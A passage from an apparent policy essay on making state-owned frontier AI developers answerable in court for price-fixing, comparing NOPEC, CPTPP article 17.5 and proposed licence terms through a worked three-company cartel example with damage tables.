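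American customers might not be able to rely on these promises in court unless Congress also wrote them into a statute, because many treaties do not operate as domestic law by themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act of 2023* (2023) is a useful model for part of the drafting. This version of NOPEC removes immunity from suit and, in a separate clause, immunity from seizure. But its list of barred defences omits comity, so an AI statute that copied the list would leave B with the defence that won the vitamin C case.

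### The CPTPP's rule on state-owned companies

The closest model in a trade treaty is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain. Article 17.5, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, requires each member to let its courts hear civil claims against companies that a foreign government owns or controls through ownership interests, if the claims are based on commercial activity in that member's territory. A member does not have to allow a type of claim that its courts would not hear against a private company.

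A footnote in the *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018) lets members open their courts to other claims as well, so the rule in article 17.5 is a minimum. The rule also has fewer exceptions than most of the chapter. For example, small state-owned companies are exempt from several duties, including disclosure, but not from this one. Sovereign wealth funds are largely outside the chapter, so a claimant could rely on article 17.5 against a developer that a fund controls, but not against the fund.

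| Issue | CPTPP | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against majority state-owned companies | Courts must be open to claims based on local commercial activity | Waiver covers any claim about a forbidden agreement |
| Seizure of property | No rule in the chapter on state-owned companies | Waiver, including before judgment |
| Private companies acting on a government's orders | Article 17.5 does not apply | Unpublished orders are no defence |
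| Disclosure | On request: state shareholdings, special voting rights, officials on the board, legal immunities | Also every order or request about prices or output |
| Agreements among competitors | Left mainly to members' own competition laws | Banned by the licence |

Article 17.5 would add little in the example even if the United States belonged to the CPTPP, which it does not. American courts can already hear the claim against A under the commercial activity exception, and B's government holds too few shares for the article to apply. The article would help more in a country that still gave foreign state-owned companies almost complete immunity. China, which applied to join the CPTPP in 2021, took roughly that position until January 2024, when its law on foreign state immunity introduced an exception for commercial activity.

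The disclosure rules would be more useful to a claimant. A customer that didn't know who owned A could ask its own government to request A's ownership figures, including shares held through other state-owned companies. But the chapter does not require a government to disclose what it has told a company to charge. The survey *Interplay of competition law and free trade agreements in regulating state-owned enterprises* observes that countries apply trade rules and competition law to these companies without coordinating them, and proposes ways to connect the two. An AI licence could connect them directly by setting the conditions for selling abroad and the rules on competition in one document.

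### Why states might refuse

Many governments that borrow from foreign investors waive immunity from both lawsuits and seizure of their assets, because lenders would otherwise charge more or refuse to lend. A state might accept a similar waiver in exchange for a licence to sell frontier AI abroad. But a state whose developer was already among the world's best could resist, because the licensing regime would achieve much less without that developer.

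The most obvious objection would be to treble damages. A European or Chinese official could fairly ask why a state-owned company should accept a penalty that no court at home would impose. The United States could offer to limit damages against licensees to the actual loss plus interest. In the example, that would reduce the judgment from $2.4 billion to a little over $800 million and probably make the promise of payment more believable. It would also weaken deterrence, because some cartels are never caught.

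Washington may worry more about reciprocity, because the United States would have to accept similar claims abroad against any developer it owned and publish its own requests to American companies. The lawyer Ted Folkman, whom Transnational Litigation Blog quotes on the Missouri case, noted that other countries accused the United States of hoarding vaccines in 2021, and asked whether Americans would have accepted a lawsuit in China over that. An official who had asked a developer to delay a model for security reasons might likewise dislike having to publish the request.

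Some orders need to stay secret. If a government tells a developer to withhold a model because it has found a way to use the model to attack power grids, publishing the reason could help attackers. The rule could let the government keep the reason secret, but not the order's existence or its effect on supply. There is probably no security reason to keep a minimum price secret.

Governments might also want to stop private lawsuits from interfering with diplomacy. They could let only public authorities enforce the terms, as NOPEC would do for oil. That would make refusal less likely, but the customers could no longer decide for themselves whether to sue, and a government could give up their claims in exchange for something else.

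### The same claim with the terms in force

Suppose that before the Geneva meeting, all four terms had been in force and Congress had written them into a statute that also barred the comity defence. The customers serve A's and B's agents in New York on the day they sue. They also ask the court to freeze A's property immediately, so that the $50 million stays in the country.

The government's order to B now helps the customers. B cannot rely on the order if the government never published it. Even if the government did, B would have no defence because the statute bars one, and other states would have known within a week that the government had broken the treaty. C's position hardly changes. Its argument about the licence condition was already weak, and it is hopeless once the licence itself forbids price agreements.

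The judgment is still $2.4 billion. Suppose B has $300 million of property in the United States, and C can pay whatever the others do not.

| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the terms | $200 million | Nothing | $2.2 billion |
| With the four terms | $250 million | $300 million | $1.85 billion |
| If each also had to pay its share by sales | $900 million | $600 million | $900 million |

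The four terms make B liable and protect the money A already has in the United States, but they bring in no money from abroad. Some of Argentina's creditors had the same difficulty. They spent more than a decade looking for property to seize, even though Argentina had waived immunity for many of the bonds on which it defaulted in 2001. In 2012 they persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled with the main holdouts in 2016, largely because American court orders had prevented it from paying its other bondholders.

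The middle row of the table also shows that the cartel could still be profitable for A. It earned $300 million from the overcharge and lost $250 million, so it is $50 million ahead even after losing the case. C earned the same $300 million but lost $1.85 billion.

A fifth term would fix this better than a broader waiver. It could require each licensee to pay its share of any final judgment or lose its licence, much as Argentina paid after default cut it off from something it needed. A would then owe $900 million, three times what it gained. The licence could also require each licensee to post a bond with a bank outside its home country, so that customers would not depend on the licensing body's willingness to punish a powerful state.

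If the fifth term also let a licensee that had paid more than its share recover the excess from the others, it would give C the right to contribution that the Supreme Court refused to create in *Texas Industries*. C would then risk less by joining a cartel than it does now, which is a real drawback. But A and B would risk far more, and a cartel would need all three to join.
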